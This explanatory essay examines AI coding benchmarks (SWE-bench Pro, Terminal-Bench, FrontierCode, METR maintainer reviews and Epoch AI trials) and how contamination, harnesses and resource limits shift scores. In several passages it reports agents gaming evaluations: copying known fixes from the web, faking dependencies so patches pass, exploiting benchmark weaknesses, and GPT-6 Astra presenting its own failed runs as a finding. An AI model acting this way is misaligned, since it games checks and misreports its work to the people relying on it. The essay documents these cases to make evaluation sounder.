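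The effect at the time seems to have been small. NIST, the US standards agency, searched the records of its own runs on Verified and found that Claude Opus 4 had sometimes looked at later changes, but never at the solution to the issue it was fixing. Only OpenAI's o3 had found a newer version of the code and used it to solve a task.

Newer models were much better at finding answers. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes an experiment at Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent and a model called Composer. A second model read the records of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at all 731 public tasks in Pro. It judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working one out, mostly from the public web. Cursor then removed the later history, restricted internet access and ran the benchmark again:

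| Model | Normal setup | Fix out of reach | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | 87.1% | 73.0% | −14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | −20.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not given | not given | less than 1 |

The company's own model came out worst, which makes the result easier to believe.

Once the answers were removed, Opus 4.8 still solved most of the tasks whose fixes it had copied. That is why its score fell by only 14 points, even though the 63% looks worse. VentureBeat reports a similar contrast for the older Opus 4.6. Datacurve, which has a rival benchmark, found that the model had read the answer in more than 12% of the attempts it reviewed, yet Cursor's restrictions hardly changed the model's score.

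It is also unclear how much this contributed to the scores that developers advertised. Anthropic's published figure for Opus 4.8 on Pro was 69.2%, close to Cursor's restricted result and far below its normal one. The two companies used different setups, so the match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that Anthropic's runs gave the model less help than Cursor's normal runs did. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, was worried enough to remove Pro from its coding index in mid-June, according to The Decoder.

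The problem does not necessarily get worse with each new model. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at Scale AI in which Claude Fable 5 exploited a weakness in Pro on 73% of a small set of tasks it had passed. The figure was 11% for Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra.

### Scale AI's repairs

Scale AI accepted much of the criticism in practice. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), released in October 2026, corrected the public set. Agents searched all 731 tasks for faults, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the agents' findings. The researchers removed 89 tasks and repaired 391, leaving 642 in the set.

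That means they repaired or removed 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate of the share that was broken. The figures measure different things, because more than half of the repairs changed only the grading files or added a fact about the working environment, often to prevent crashes and timeouts. In 156 tasks, or 21% of the original set, the main fault was that the tests required something the instructions left out or contradicted. This is close to OpenAI's count excluding tasks with weak tests, a reassuring match between a rival's audit and the owner's repairs.

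In one of the 156 tasks, the agent has to list the applications on a Mac. When the program can't read an application's name, it has to fall back on the name of the folder. Agents reported the folder's full name, `Sample.app`, but the test required `Sample`. No agent solved this task until the engineers added an instruction to drop the `.app` ending, after which all five agents they tried solved it.

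The engineers added the missing requirement to the instructions rather than rewriting the hidden tests to match them. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, then had to solve the new version from the text alone. If the tests were faulty, the researchers generally discarded the task.

They also cut the agents off from the internet, because one leading model had copied the original fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The other 114 are about 16% of the benchmark, in line with Cursor's result for Opus 4.8. When some agents couldn't download software they needed, they cheated by making a fake version outside their patch. This worked on the agent's machine, so Scale AI now grades each patch on a clean copy.

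Scores rose under these conditions. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the repaired tasks, all but four, and GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9%. Even Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model, solved 87.2%. These results are the best evidence that leading agents can do this kind of work without looking up the answer, and that by late 2026 many of their failures on the original Pro were caused by flaws in the benchmark.

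The 99.4% score may overstate skill. The fixes were public before these models came out, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking the internet doesn't remove what a model learned in training. The new instructions also describe more of what the tests check, so the tasks require less interpretation than before. Finally, the researchers looked for faults in the tasks partly by studying the failures of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so they were more likely to catch a fault that made Opus 5 fail than one that affected a model they hadn't used. This may have helped Opus 5 take first place. The engineers' checks limit this bias, and that search accounted for only 54 of the suspected tasks, but some bias probably remains.

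### Which errors raise scores and which lower them

| Source of error | Effect on scores | Size, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow or too wide, or instructions that mislead | Lowers | At least 82 of 500 tasks on Verified, mostly of this kind; roughly 150 to 180 of 731 on Pro |
| Crashes and other grading faults | Mostly lowers | Common on Pro, but the effect on scores is unclear |
| Weak tests | Raises | About one in five passing patches on Verified |
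| Solution in the issue text | Raises | About a third of passing patches in a 2024 check of SWE-bench |
| Fix remembered from training | Raises | Unknown |
| Fix looked up during the run | Raises | 14 and 21 points on Pro for two models, under 1 for a third |

*Cross-Context Verification* also cites the 2024 check by Aleithan and colleagues. The Django username task would count as a case, since the issue suggests using `\Z`.

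The errors affect some models more than others, though they may have roughly canceled out for a leading model on the original Pro. Strict tests lower the score of an agent that solves the task in its own way, while access to the fix added 21 points to Composer 2.5's score and almost nothing to Opus 4.6's. Comparisons between models are therefore much less reliable than the broad finding that good agents can resolve most well-described issues. When two models are a few points apart on Verified or the original Pro, flaws in the benchmark could easily explain the gap.

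Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish audit results, the unstated requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. SWE-bench Pro now has most of this, but it still lacks a way to tell how many of the fixes a model had already memorized.

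## What does Terminal-Bench test, and how much do scores depend on the set-up?

Terminal-Bench tests whether an agent can finish technical jobs through a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. Stanford University and the Laude Institute lead the project, and outside contributors write most of the tasks. The maintainers have repaired or replaced the tasks several times since 2025, so a score means little without a version number. The harness, the time limit and even the amount of memory can change a score by more than the usual gap between leading models.

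### The parts of a task

Each task has a written instruction, a reference solution, a set of tests and a container, which is an isolated copy of a computer system with the files and programs the task needs. The agent works in the container until it decides it has finished or runs out of time, and then the tests run.

Terminal-Bench grades the state of the system after the agent has finished, whereas SWE-bench grades a patch to an existing repository. A Terminal-Bench task can therefore be almost anything that leaves a checkable result, such as a working server or a file with the right numbers. Anthropic illustrates this kind of grading with a flight-booking agent, where the grader checks whether the reservation is in the database rather than relying on the agent's claim that it booked the flight.

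The agent can complete the task in any way, which matters because agents often don't work the way people do. *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a separate benchmark built from recordings of developers using their terminals. Agents often found valid solutions using quite different commands from the developer's, with a typical overlap of only 21.4%, so a grader that compared commands would reject many valid solutions.

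### A real task: two peaks in a spectrum

One of the original tasks comes from laboratory science. The agent gets a data file from a Raman spectrometer, which shines light on a sample and measures the light that scatters back. The agent has to fit a curve to each of the two known peaks in the spectrum, which means finding the position, height and width that best match the measurements.

The task is difficult because the file gives the positions of these peaks as wavelengths in nanometers, while scientists usually give them as wavenumbers, measured in waves per centimeter. An agent that notices this can convert the data with a line of arithmetic and then look for the peaks in the right places.

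The Terminal-Bench team described a failed attempt in which the agent looked for the peaks at their usual wavenumbers in a file that listed wavelengths. The fitting program still produced an answer, but some of the heights were negative, which would make the "peak" a dip, and some of the widths were enormous. The agent said it was checking whether the results were sensible, but it missed the problem.

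To grade this task, a test only has to compare the agent's numbers with the correct ones, allowing for small differences in method. Nonsensical numbers fail even if the fitting script ran without errors. The code may have been good, but the agent had misunderstood the data. Many Terminal-Bench tasks depend on this sort of technical judgment as much as on programming.

### Six versions in eighteen months

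*Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists the dates and sizes of the benchmark's main releases. It is by Snorkel AI, a data company that has contributed tasks and funding to the benchmark. Version 4.1 was in use by November 2026.

| Version | Date | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder, more carefully chosen tasks |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks |
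| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New and much harder set |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | Eight tasks removed, about 20 repaired, longer time limits |
| 4.1 | By November 2026 | 66 | Same tasks, improved tests |

Early agents could fail for basic reasons. When the team asked an agent running GPT-4.1 to build the Linux kernel, it opened a simple text editor, couldn't operate it and gave up. Vals AI, which runs its own tests of models, reports that no model scored above 50% on the benchmark's hard tasks when they first came out. Merrill, Shaw and colleagues report in their paper on version 2.0 that the leading agents scored below 65%. Claude Mythos Preview later scored 82% on that version.

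By then it was clear that flaws in the benchmark caused some of the remaining failures, as with SWE-bench. Terminal-Bench (2026) explains the repairs in version 2.1. Nine tasks relied on outside software that had changed since the tasks were written. Eight allowed too little time, memory or processing power for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests. In one, the agent had to speed up a database query written for PostgreSQL, but the tests required the query language of a different system, Spark.

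*Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, compared 19 agents on versions 2.0 and 2.1. Scores rose by up to 12 points on the newer version, but the ranking hardly changed. The overall order therefore seems fairly reliable, though not every comparison within it is. On 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about five points lower in Claude Code than in Terminus 2, a plain harness from the Terminal-Bench team (58.0% against 62.9%). The repairs in 2.1 reversed this, and it scored about six points higher in Claude Code (70.1% against 63.8%).

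Models soon came close to saturating version 2.1. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists 91.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 89.9% for GPT-6 Astra. The maintainers had already moved on to version 3.0, which has 74 tasks in seven domains. The best model at its launch, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 34.4%.

Here is how the same models did on three versions, according to the Terminal-Bench team and Snorkel AI:

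| Model | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 44.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% | 12.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% | 12.4% |

Fable 5 scored 83.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but 33.8% on Terminal-Bench 3.0 because the maintainers had collected harder tasks, not because the model had become worse. Neither score is an estimate of how much technical work Fable 5 can do, because the maintainers didn't draw either set of tasks at random from the work that people need done.

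Version 3.0, the harder set, separates the models better than version 2.1. Fable 5 solved about 1.1 times as many tasks as GPT-5.6 Luna on 2.1, but more than twice as many on 3.0. Its lead over Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 points to 12.7.

Version 4.0 was meant as maintenance, but it changed the results too. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had been almost level on 3.0. On 4.0, Fable 5 rose to 44.5% and Sol to only 37.3%. Removing eight tasks could have raised Fable 5 to about 38% at most, even if it had failed all eight before. The rest of its gain must come from the repairs, the looser limits, different settings or luck. (Grok 4.5 also switched harnesses between the two versions, which may help explain why it fell.)

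### The newest scores

Scores have risen quickly on the harder tasks as well. On the version 4.0 leaderboard that Snorkel AI published in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 64.8%. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2%, close to the 57.9% OpenAI had announced, according to The Next Web (2026).

In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in first place with 67.2%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (65.2%) and GPT-6.2 Astra (64.1%). Snorkel AI lists Kimi at 60.9% on the same version, behind two Claude models. Artificial Analysis runs the benchmark in a minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent, according to the newsletter The Code. Snorkel AI's leaderboard mostly uses each company's own harness. This difference could account for the gap in Kimi's scores, though neither source tests this.

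Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page also lists results for newer versions of the benchmark. On version 4.1, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are tied at 65.8%, behind an entry called Copilot Fusion at 71.2%. The best scores have roughly doubled since July, although part of the rise comes from changes to the benchmark. Several models' scores are too close to name a clear leader.

### One model in several harnesses

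Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for combinations of model and harness because a model's score can depend on the harness, as GPT-5.5's results on version 2.1 show. The figures below come from the Terminal-Bench leaderboard and R&D World (2026), which collected the companies' own results.

| Who ran GPT-5.5 | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | not given | 88.0% |
| Terminal-Bench leaderboard | Codex | 83.4% |
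| Anthropic | mini-SWE-agent | about 81% |
| Terminal-Bench leaderboard | Terminus 2 | 78.2% |

The lowest and highest scores are almost ten points apart, twice the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on the same version. Each company's figures also made its own products look better. Anthropic reported 88.0% for Claude Mythos 5, while OpenAI's comparison gave it 84.3%. This need not be dishonest, since a company knows how to get the best results from its own model.

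The leaderboard runs give the cleanest comparison. GPT-5.5 scored about five points lower in Terminus 2, which gives the model only a terminal to type into, than in Codex. Fable 5 scored about three points lower in Terminus 2 than in Claude Code, though the margins of error for its two scores overlap. Models don't always do better in their own company's harness. Snorkel AI lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 73.9% in Terminus 2 and 65.8% in Google's Gemini CLI.

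Buchanan and her co-authors found a much larger effect with some other OpenAI models, whose scores fell by up to 29.9 points when they switched from Codex to Terminus 2. The gap closed when the researchers raised the budget for each task. They concluded that the models in Terminus 2 were running out of time, not failing because the harness made the tasks too hard. Chu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on their own benchmark, where the choice of harness mainly affected cost-effectiveness and not the best achievable score.

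If that is right, comparing harnesses under a tight time limit largely measures speed rather than which jobs the agent can do. Speed still matters to a company paying for an agent.

### Memory and processing power

Anthropic found another source of variation when its scores on version 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container problems, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

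Each task has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system shut down any container that exceeded this amount, even for a moment. The official leaderboard used a service that allowed brief overruns.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes the experiment that followed. The company ran one Claude model under six settings, from the strict limit to no limit, and kept the harness and tasks the same. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of attempts under the strict limit to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no limit.

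Raising the resource limit to as much as three times the recommended amount did not clearly change the score. Most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose faster than the errors fell. With no limit, the score was 6 points higher than under the strict limit, a difference that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

The extra memory had started to help the agent solve tasks. In one task, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several quantities depend on one another. Some models begin by installing many standard data-science packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container crashes during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch using only Python's standard library, which needs much less memory.

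Both approaches are reasonable, and the limit determines which one succeeds. A programmer on a modern laptop would usually install the packages, so I wouldn't assume the stricter limit is fairer.

Anthropic found the same pattern with its other models, though the size of the effect varied. It has not rigorously tested models from other companies. It also ran a smaller experiment on SWE-bench, with 227 problems and ten attempts at each. Five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, which is about what you would expect because SWE-bench tasks generally need less memory.

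The company recommends that benchmarks set a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher limit at which the container shuts down. It advises skepticism about leads of less than three points until test conditions are published and matched. That threshold seems about right for scores measured on similar machines, but too low when the harness also differs.

### Time, tokens and cost

In September 2025, Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) required everyone on the leaderboard to use the same time limits, after an agent called OB-1 had run with altered ones. OB-1's developers resubmitted with the correct limits and took first place again, so its ranking hadn't depended on the extra time.

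For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team followed Anthropic's approach. It ran the tasks with far more resources than they needed, then set limits high enough not to affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely or never reach.

Token limits can still affect scores. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its run on version 4.0, more than three times as many as Claude Opus 5, and sometimes hit the limit on the length of a single output. The team had not turned on a setting for longer outputs, which might have helped. Companies also choose their own limits. Anthropic allowed Mythos Preview a million tokens per task when it scored 82% on version 2.0, according to the summary page *Terminal-Bench 2.0*.

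The cost of a full run varies enormously, even between models with the same score:

| Model on version 4.0 | Score | Cost of the full run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.2% | about $600 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2% | about $3,300 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.9% | about $6,200 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.4% | about $100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.4% | about $9,600 |

Snorkel AI doesn't adjust these totals for each model's effort setting, and a model might have scored nearly as well at a cheaper one. Still, the scores alone don't show the tenfold difference in price between GPT-6.1 Sol and Fable 5.1. Sonnet 5 cost more than any other model on the list but scored near the bottom, so using more tokens doesn't reliably improve the result.

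### How much is luck?

An agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, because language models choose their words partly at random. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, using 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models in two harnesses. A score based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the run.

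The Terminal-Bench leaderboard therefore calls for five attempts at each task and reports a margin of error. On version 4.0, Opus 5.5 scored 64.8% plus or minus 3.1 points, and GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2% plus or minus 2.8. This is decent evidence that Opus 5.5 did better under those conditions. Fable 5.1, at 57.9%, is effectively tied with Astra.

The margins of error cover only the variation between runs, not the effects of the harness, the hardware or the maintainers' choice of 66 tasks. Each task is worth 1.5 points, so replacing two or three could reorder the top of the table.

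### Separating the work from the grading

In version 3.0, the maintainers moved grading from the agent's container to a separate one that holds the tests. When an attempt ends, the system copies over the files that the task asked for, which might be source code, a database, a mathematical proof or a musical score. The agent never has access to the grading container, so it can't edit the tests or write itself a passing grade there.

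Some tests have to run the program that the agent wrote, so a malicious program could still interfere with the grading from inside. Version 4.1 therefore runs such programs in a separate process with restricted permissions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

Saving the files also means that the maintainers can correct a faulty test without paying for the whole benchmark again. Their version numbers tell users how much work each update requires:

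- If the first number changes, as from 3.0 to 4.0, the agents must **rerun** the tasks, because the instructions, the resources or the tasks themselves have changed.
- If the second number changes, as from 4.0 to 4.1, the maintainers only need to **regrade** the saved files with the new tests.
- If the third number changes, everyone can **reuse** the old scores, because the update affects only details such as documentation.

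This is a sensible way to deal with faulty tasks, which stayed in SWE-bench for too long. But the numbering makes the history harder to follow, because a reader could easily take version 4.0 for a new, harder set of tasks when it is mostly the tasks from 3.0 with better conditions.

Separate containers don't stop an agent from looking up the answer, because Terminal-Bench publishes its tasks and solutions and lets agents use the internet, as people doing these jobs would. From version 3.0, the instructions tell agents not to look for solutions to the specific task, which the team calls "surprisingly effective". Another agent also examines the record of every successful attempt, and any attempt that obtained the answer elsewhere scores zero, though reading a software manual online is allowed.

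Some of the worst cases involved the people submitting agents. The Terminal-Bench team removed OB-1 from the leaderboard after finding that its developers had hidden encrypted solutions inside the agent. Another developer uploaded the tests along with its agent, and said this was an accident. A third agent, ForgeCode, sometimes downloaded a solution and saved it in its own instructions before starting work, and the team changed the scores for those attempts to zero.

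### How much of it is writing software?

Artificial Analysis publishes the names of all 66 tasks in version 4.1. Judging by the names, about a third are mainly about writing, repairing or speeding up software. They include `payments-pipeline-fix`, `react-lead-form` and `vf2-speedup-networkx`. The names are only a rough guide, and several tasks could be counted either as software work or as something else.

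The remaining tasks cover a wide range of technical work. `freecad-impeller` involves computer-aided design, `medical-claims-processing` is office work, and `satb-audio-transcription` involves choral music. Others deal with chemistry, chip design, freight schedules and mathematical proofs. An agent will usually write some code for these tasks, but often only to get an answer, with no expectation that anyone will maintain the code.

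Some tasks involve computer security, and models may refuse them on safety grounds, so a failure doesn't always show a lack of skill. Artificial Analysis gives zero to any attempt that ends in a refusal. The maintainers removed two tasks from version 4.0 because of refusals, but refusals were still among the main causes of the remaining errors.

Chu and colleagues also doubt that the benchmark represents ordinary terminal work. They argue that experts who write tasks by hand tend to make them difficult by contriving puzzles. Their own 200 reviewed tasks come from recordings developers made of their work, and the best system they tested solved 62.5%. Scores on the two benchmarks had a correlation of only 0.20, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

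I would not read too much into that figure, which comes from tests of only eight models and six harnesses. When the systems are all fairly strong, small random differences can hide a real relationship. Developers also tend to record tidy demonstrations rather than long, messy jobs. But the result is a good reason not to assume that the top agent on Terminal-Bench will also be the best at everyday terminal work.

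## Would a working developer accept code that passes the tests?

Working developers would often reject code that passes the tests, at least on the first try. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers reviewed agents' patches that had passed SWE-bench's hidden tests and accepted about 40% of them, compared with 68% of the human-written gold patches. The agents in that study date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones do better, but even the best are some way from reliably writing code that a maintainer would accept unchanged.

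### What the tests leave out

Code can pass its tests and still repeat a rule from another file, as the shop example showed. It can also be hard to read or ignore the project's conventions. A new feature may work but be of little use if nobody has documented it. A patch can also fix the reported bug but change other behavior that no test covers.

One task that METR gave an agent in 2025 was to write a JavaScript function that cuts a section out of a text, counting characters as a reader would see them. (A family emoji looks like one character, but the computer stores it as several.) The agent's version contains these lines:

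```js
count = breaks.length + 1;
if ( count === 0 ) {
	return '';
}
```

`breaks` is a list, which can't have fewer than zero items, so `count` is always at least 1 and the check never does anything. No test of the function's results could catch this, because deleting the check wouldn't change those results. But the next programmer to read the function will have to work out why the check is there.

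The agent also made the function check the types of its three inputs, which the human version doesn't do. Only someone who knows the project can say whether the extra checks are welcome.

### METR's first comparison

That function was one of 18 tasks in METR's *Research Update* (2025), which compared automatic grading with human judgment. Fifteen of the tasks came from stdlib-js and three from Hypothesis, both large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to complete each task, averaging 1.3 hours.

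METR gave the tasks to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic harness. The agent passed all the original author's tests on 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then read one patch for each of 15 tasks and judged whether the project could merge it without substantial extra work. They found none of the 15 fit to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, which these projects expect from contributors. Three had missing or poor documentation, and three had problems with formatting or type declarations. Two were hard to read or had other quality problems. One didn't correctly do what the task required.

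The 11 patches that failed the tests had most of these quality faults about as often as the patches that passed. So in this small sample, passing the tests was strong evidence that the code worked but very little evidence that the rest of the job was done.

The study's four passing patches are too few to support a precise estimate. The reviewers worked for METR, not for the projects, and they didn't grade any human patches the same way, so it is hard to tell how strict they were.

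### Maintainers grade the patches

For METR's 2026 study, four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. About 265 of the patches had passed the hidden tests, and the rest seem to be a separate sample of patches that had failed. The patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the agents' scores on those tasks were close to their scores on the full set.

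The maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches. METR didn't tell them which patches people had written, though they could sometimes have guessed or recognized a fix their own project had merged years before.

They accepted only 68% of the gold patches, every one of which a maintainer had once merged. Reviewers evidently disagree with each other, and a project's standards may have changed since the original fix. It would therefore be unfair to compare the agents with a perfect score. METR's averages imply roughly the following:

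| | Agents' patches that passed the tests | Human gold patches |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | about 40% | 68% |
| Rated at least 80% of the way to acceptable | a little under 60% | about 85% |

By SWE-bench's grading, the five models solved about 58% of the tasks on average, but maintainers accepted patches for only about 23%. METR divides the second figure by 0.68 to allow for reviewers who are strict with everyone, which raises it to about 33%. The remaining gap is 24 points, with a standard error of 2.7, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

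In these calculations, METR assumes that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers read 31 failed patches on 27 issues, and they would have merged a failed patch on only one of those issues. This result is compatible with OpenAI's finding that many of Verified's tests are unfair, because OpenAI looked at tasks that a strong model kept failing, while METR's sample was small and included weaker models, which fail for ordinary reasons more often.

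### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainer gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. Poor quality includes long-winded code and disregard for the project's standards. Maintainers judged that some patches didn't properly fix the issue even though they had passed every hidden test, which is further evidence that weak tests inflate SWE-bench scores.

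Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches changed from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't work. They accepted Claude Opus 4's patches hardly more often than 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of the patches they rejected now worked and had only quality problems, where the older model would have failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

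The gap also varied by project. After the adjustment for strictness, it was about 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its larger gap could reflect that person's standards as easily as the project's.

The maintainers ignored missing tests, at METR's request, because nobody had told the agents to write any. In 2025 all four of the passing patches had this fault, so the acceptance rate might well have been lower under normal rules. The reviews were probably less reliable because the projects' continuous integration no longer worked on such old code. The maintainers had to rely on reading the code and on METR's assurance that the patches had passed a set of tests.

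METR also looked at whether the gap was growing. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score. When METR included only the models that had been the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, so the trend is too uncertain to project forward.

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and METR warns that more recent models might have different results. The best evidence on those models comes from a benchmark that tries to automate the maintainer's judgment.

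### FrontierCode

Cognition released the first version of FrontierCode in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 of the projects' maintainers wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. The instructions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, but they come with the project's guidelines on tests, formatting and style.

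The maintainers don't read the agents' patches. They write down in advance what they would look for in a review, and the benchmark then applies their criteria automatically. Some are ordinary hidden tests. Others check things that SWE-bench ignores:

- The agent's own tests must fail on the old code. If they pass, they can't have captured the problem.
- The patch must stay within limits on its size and on which files it changes.
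- A language model reads the patch and judges whether it meets written criteria for readability and design.

A language model can also adapt the hidden tests to the agent's code, so that an agent doesn't fail for choosing a different function name. This is meant to fix the fault that OpenAI found in the pylint task.

As in version 2.0, a patch that fails any blocking criterion gets zero. To find gaps in the criteria, each task's author tries to earn a good score with deliberately bad code, and writes a valid solution quite unlike the original to check that it passes.

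One published task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project that prints warnings in many places. The agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the function, but when a warning ran over several lines, it used the function only for the first line and sent the others straight to `std::cerr`, the program's error output. The user sees the same text, but if somebody later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of each long warning would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen. The patch scored zero because the maintainer had made this requirement a blocking criterion.

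It is a design fault that most reviewers would probably want fixed, but a programmer could correct it in a few minutes. A zero on FrontierCode can therefore mean anything from a patch that doesn't work to one that needs a short comment from a reviewer.

At the launch, Opus 4.8 came first with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 51.8% on all 150. It scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest, followed by GPT-5.5 with 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 4.7%. The best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K2.6, scored 3.8% on the same 50.

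The share of patches that a maintainer would merge is at least as high as these scores, because a patch that meets every blocking criterion can still lose points for style. For example, a model would score 48% if 60% of its patches were acceptable and those patches earned 80% of the points on average.

Later that month, LLM Stats' *FrontierCode* page listed a score of 46.3% for Claude Fable 5, without making clear which set of tasks it covers. That would be 12 points higher than Opus 4.8's score on the 100 hardest tasks, or more than triple its score on the 50 hardest.

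Cognition has since revised the benchmark twice. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the first revision gives zero to any run that looked up the solution online. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November on version 2.0, so its score does not show a three-point gain since June.

Outsiders can't easily check how good FrontierCode's grading is. Lu and colleagues say it accepts bad patches 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro does, but Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. That is a reasonable precaution after what happened to SWE-bench, but it means readers have to trust Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Epoch AI, which reviews other groups' benchmarks, rates version 1.1 "Not enough info".

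### Code from private companies

Most commercial software, unlike open-source projects, depends on business rules that outsiders have never seen. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests agents on private code licensed from companies. In September, eight combinations of model and harness each attempted ten tasks eight times, for a total of 640 runs.

| Model | Harness | Solved |
|---|---|---|
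| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex CLI | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini CLI | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok Build | 23.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse Code | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex CLI | 16.2% |

In one task, a billing service is sending invoices without tax. Some businesses set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service based on the buyer's address, and some collect no tax at all. Certain customers are exempt regardless of which business is billing them. If the tax service rejects an address, the program has to report the problem but still send the invoice. After the customer pays, the program has to file the sale with the tax service under the right invoice number. The agent gets all this in fewer than 200 words and has to find out from the code how the company stores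 each setting.

Real-SWE uses an automatic verifier and, unlike METR's maintainers, doesn't judge whether anyone would accept the code. Its low scores therefore mean that the agents' changes failed a check, not that a reviewer disliked their style. Specific Labs says that agents can find all the verifier's requirements in the instructions or the surrounding code and tools, but it also calls its prompts slightly underspecified. Some failures may come from requirements that a company's own engineer would have known or asked about.

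Ten tasks are too few to rank the agents reliably. Fable 5.1 succeeded in about 31 of its 80 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in about 27, a difference that one task could produce. The broader result, that the best agent failed on these tasks more often than it succeeded, is more believable. In the same month, Morph listed a score of 89.9% on SWE-bench Pro.

### Epoch AI tries to hand over its own work

An employer who knows exactly what good work looks like can apply an even stricter standard. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

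In a similar trial in October, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded each piece of work against a list of requirements that Epoch would expect an employee to meet. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for changes.

GPT-6 Astra made one mistake that an ordinary test would probably miss. It was running a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

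Programming was only part of the trial. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say the 11 tasks in October ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong and colleagues found that the models did better at clearly defined work, including coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment. But their summary doesn't include coding's share of the trial or a separate score for it, so the 65% shouldn't be quoted as a result about software.

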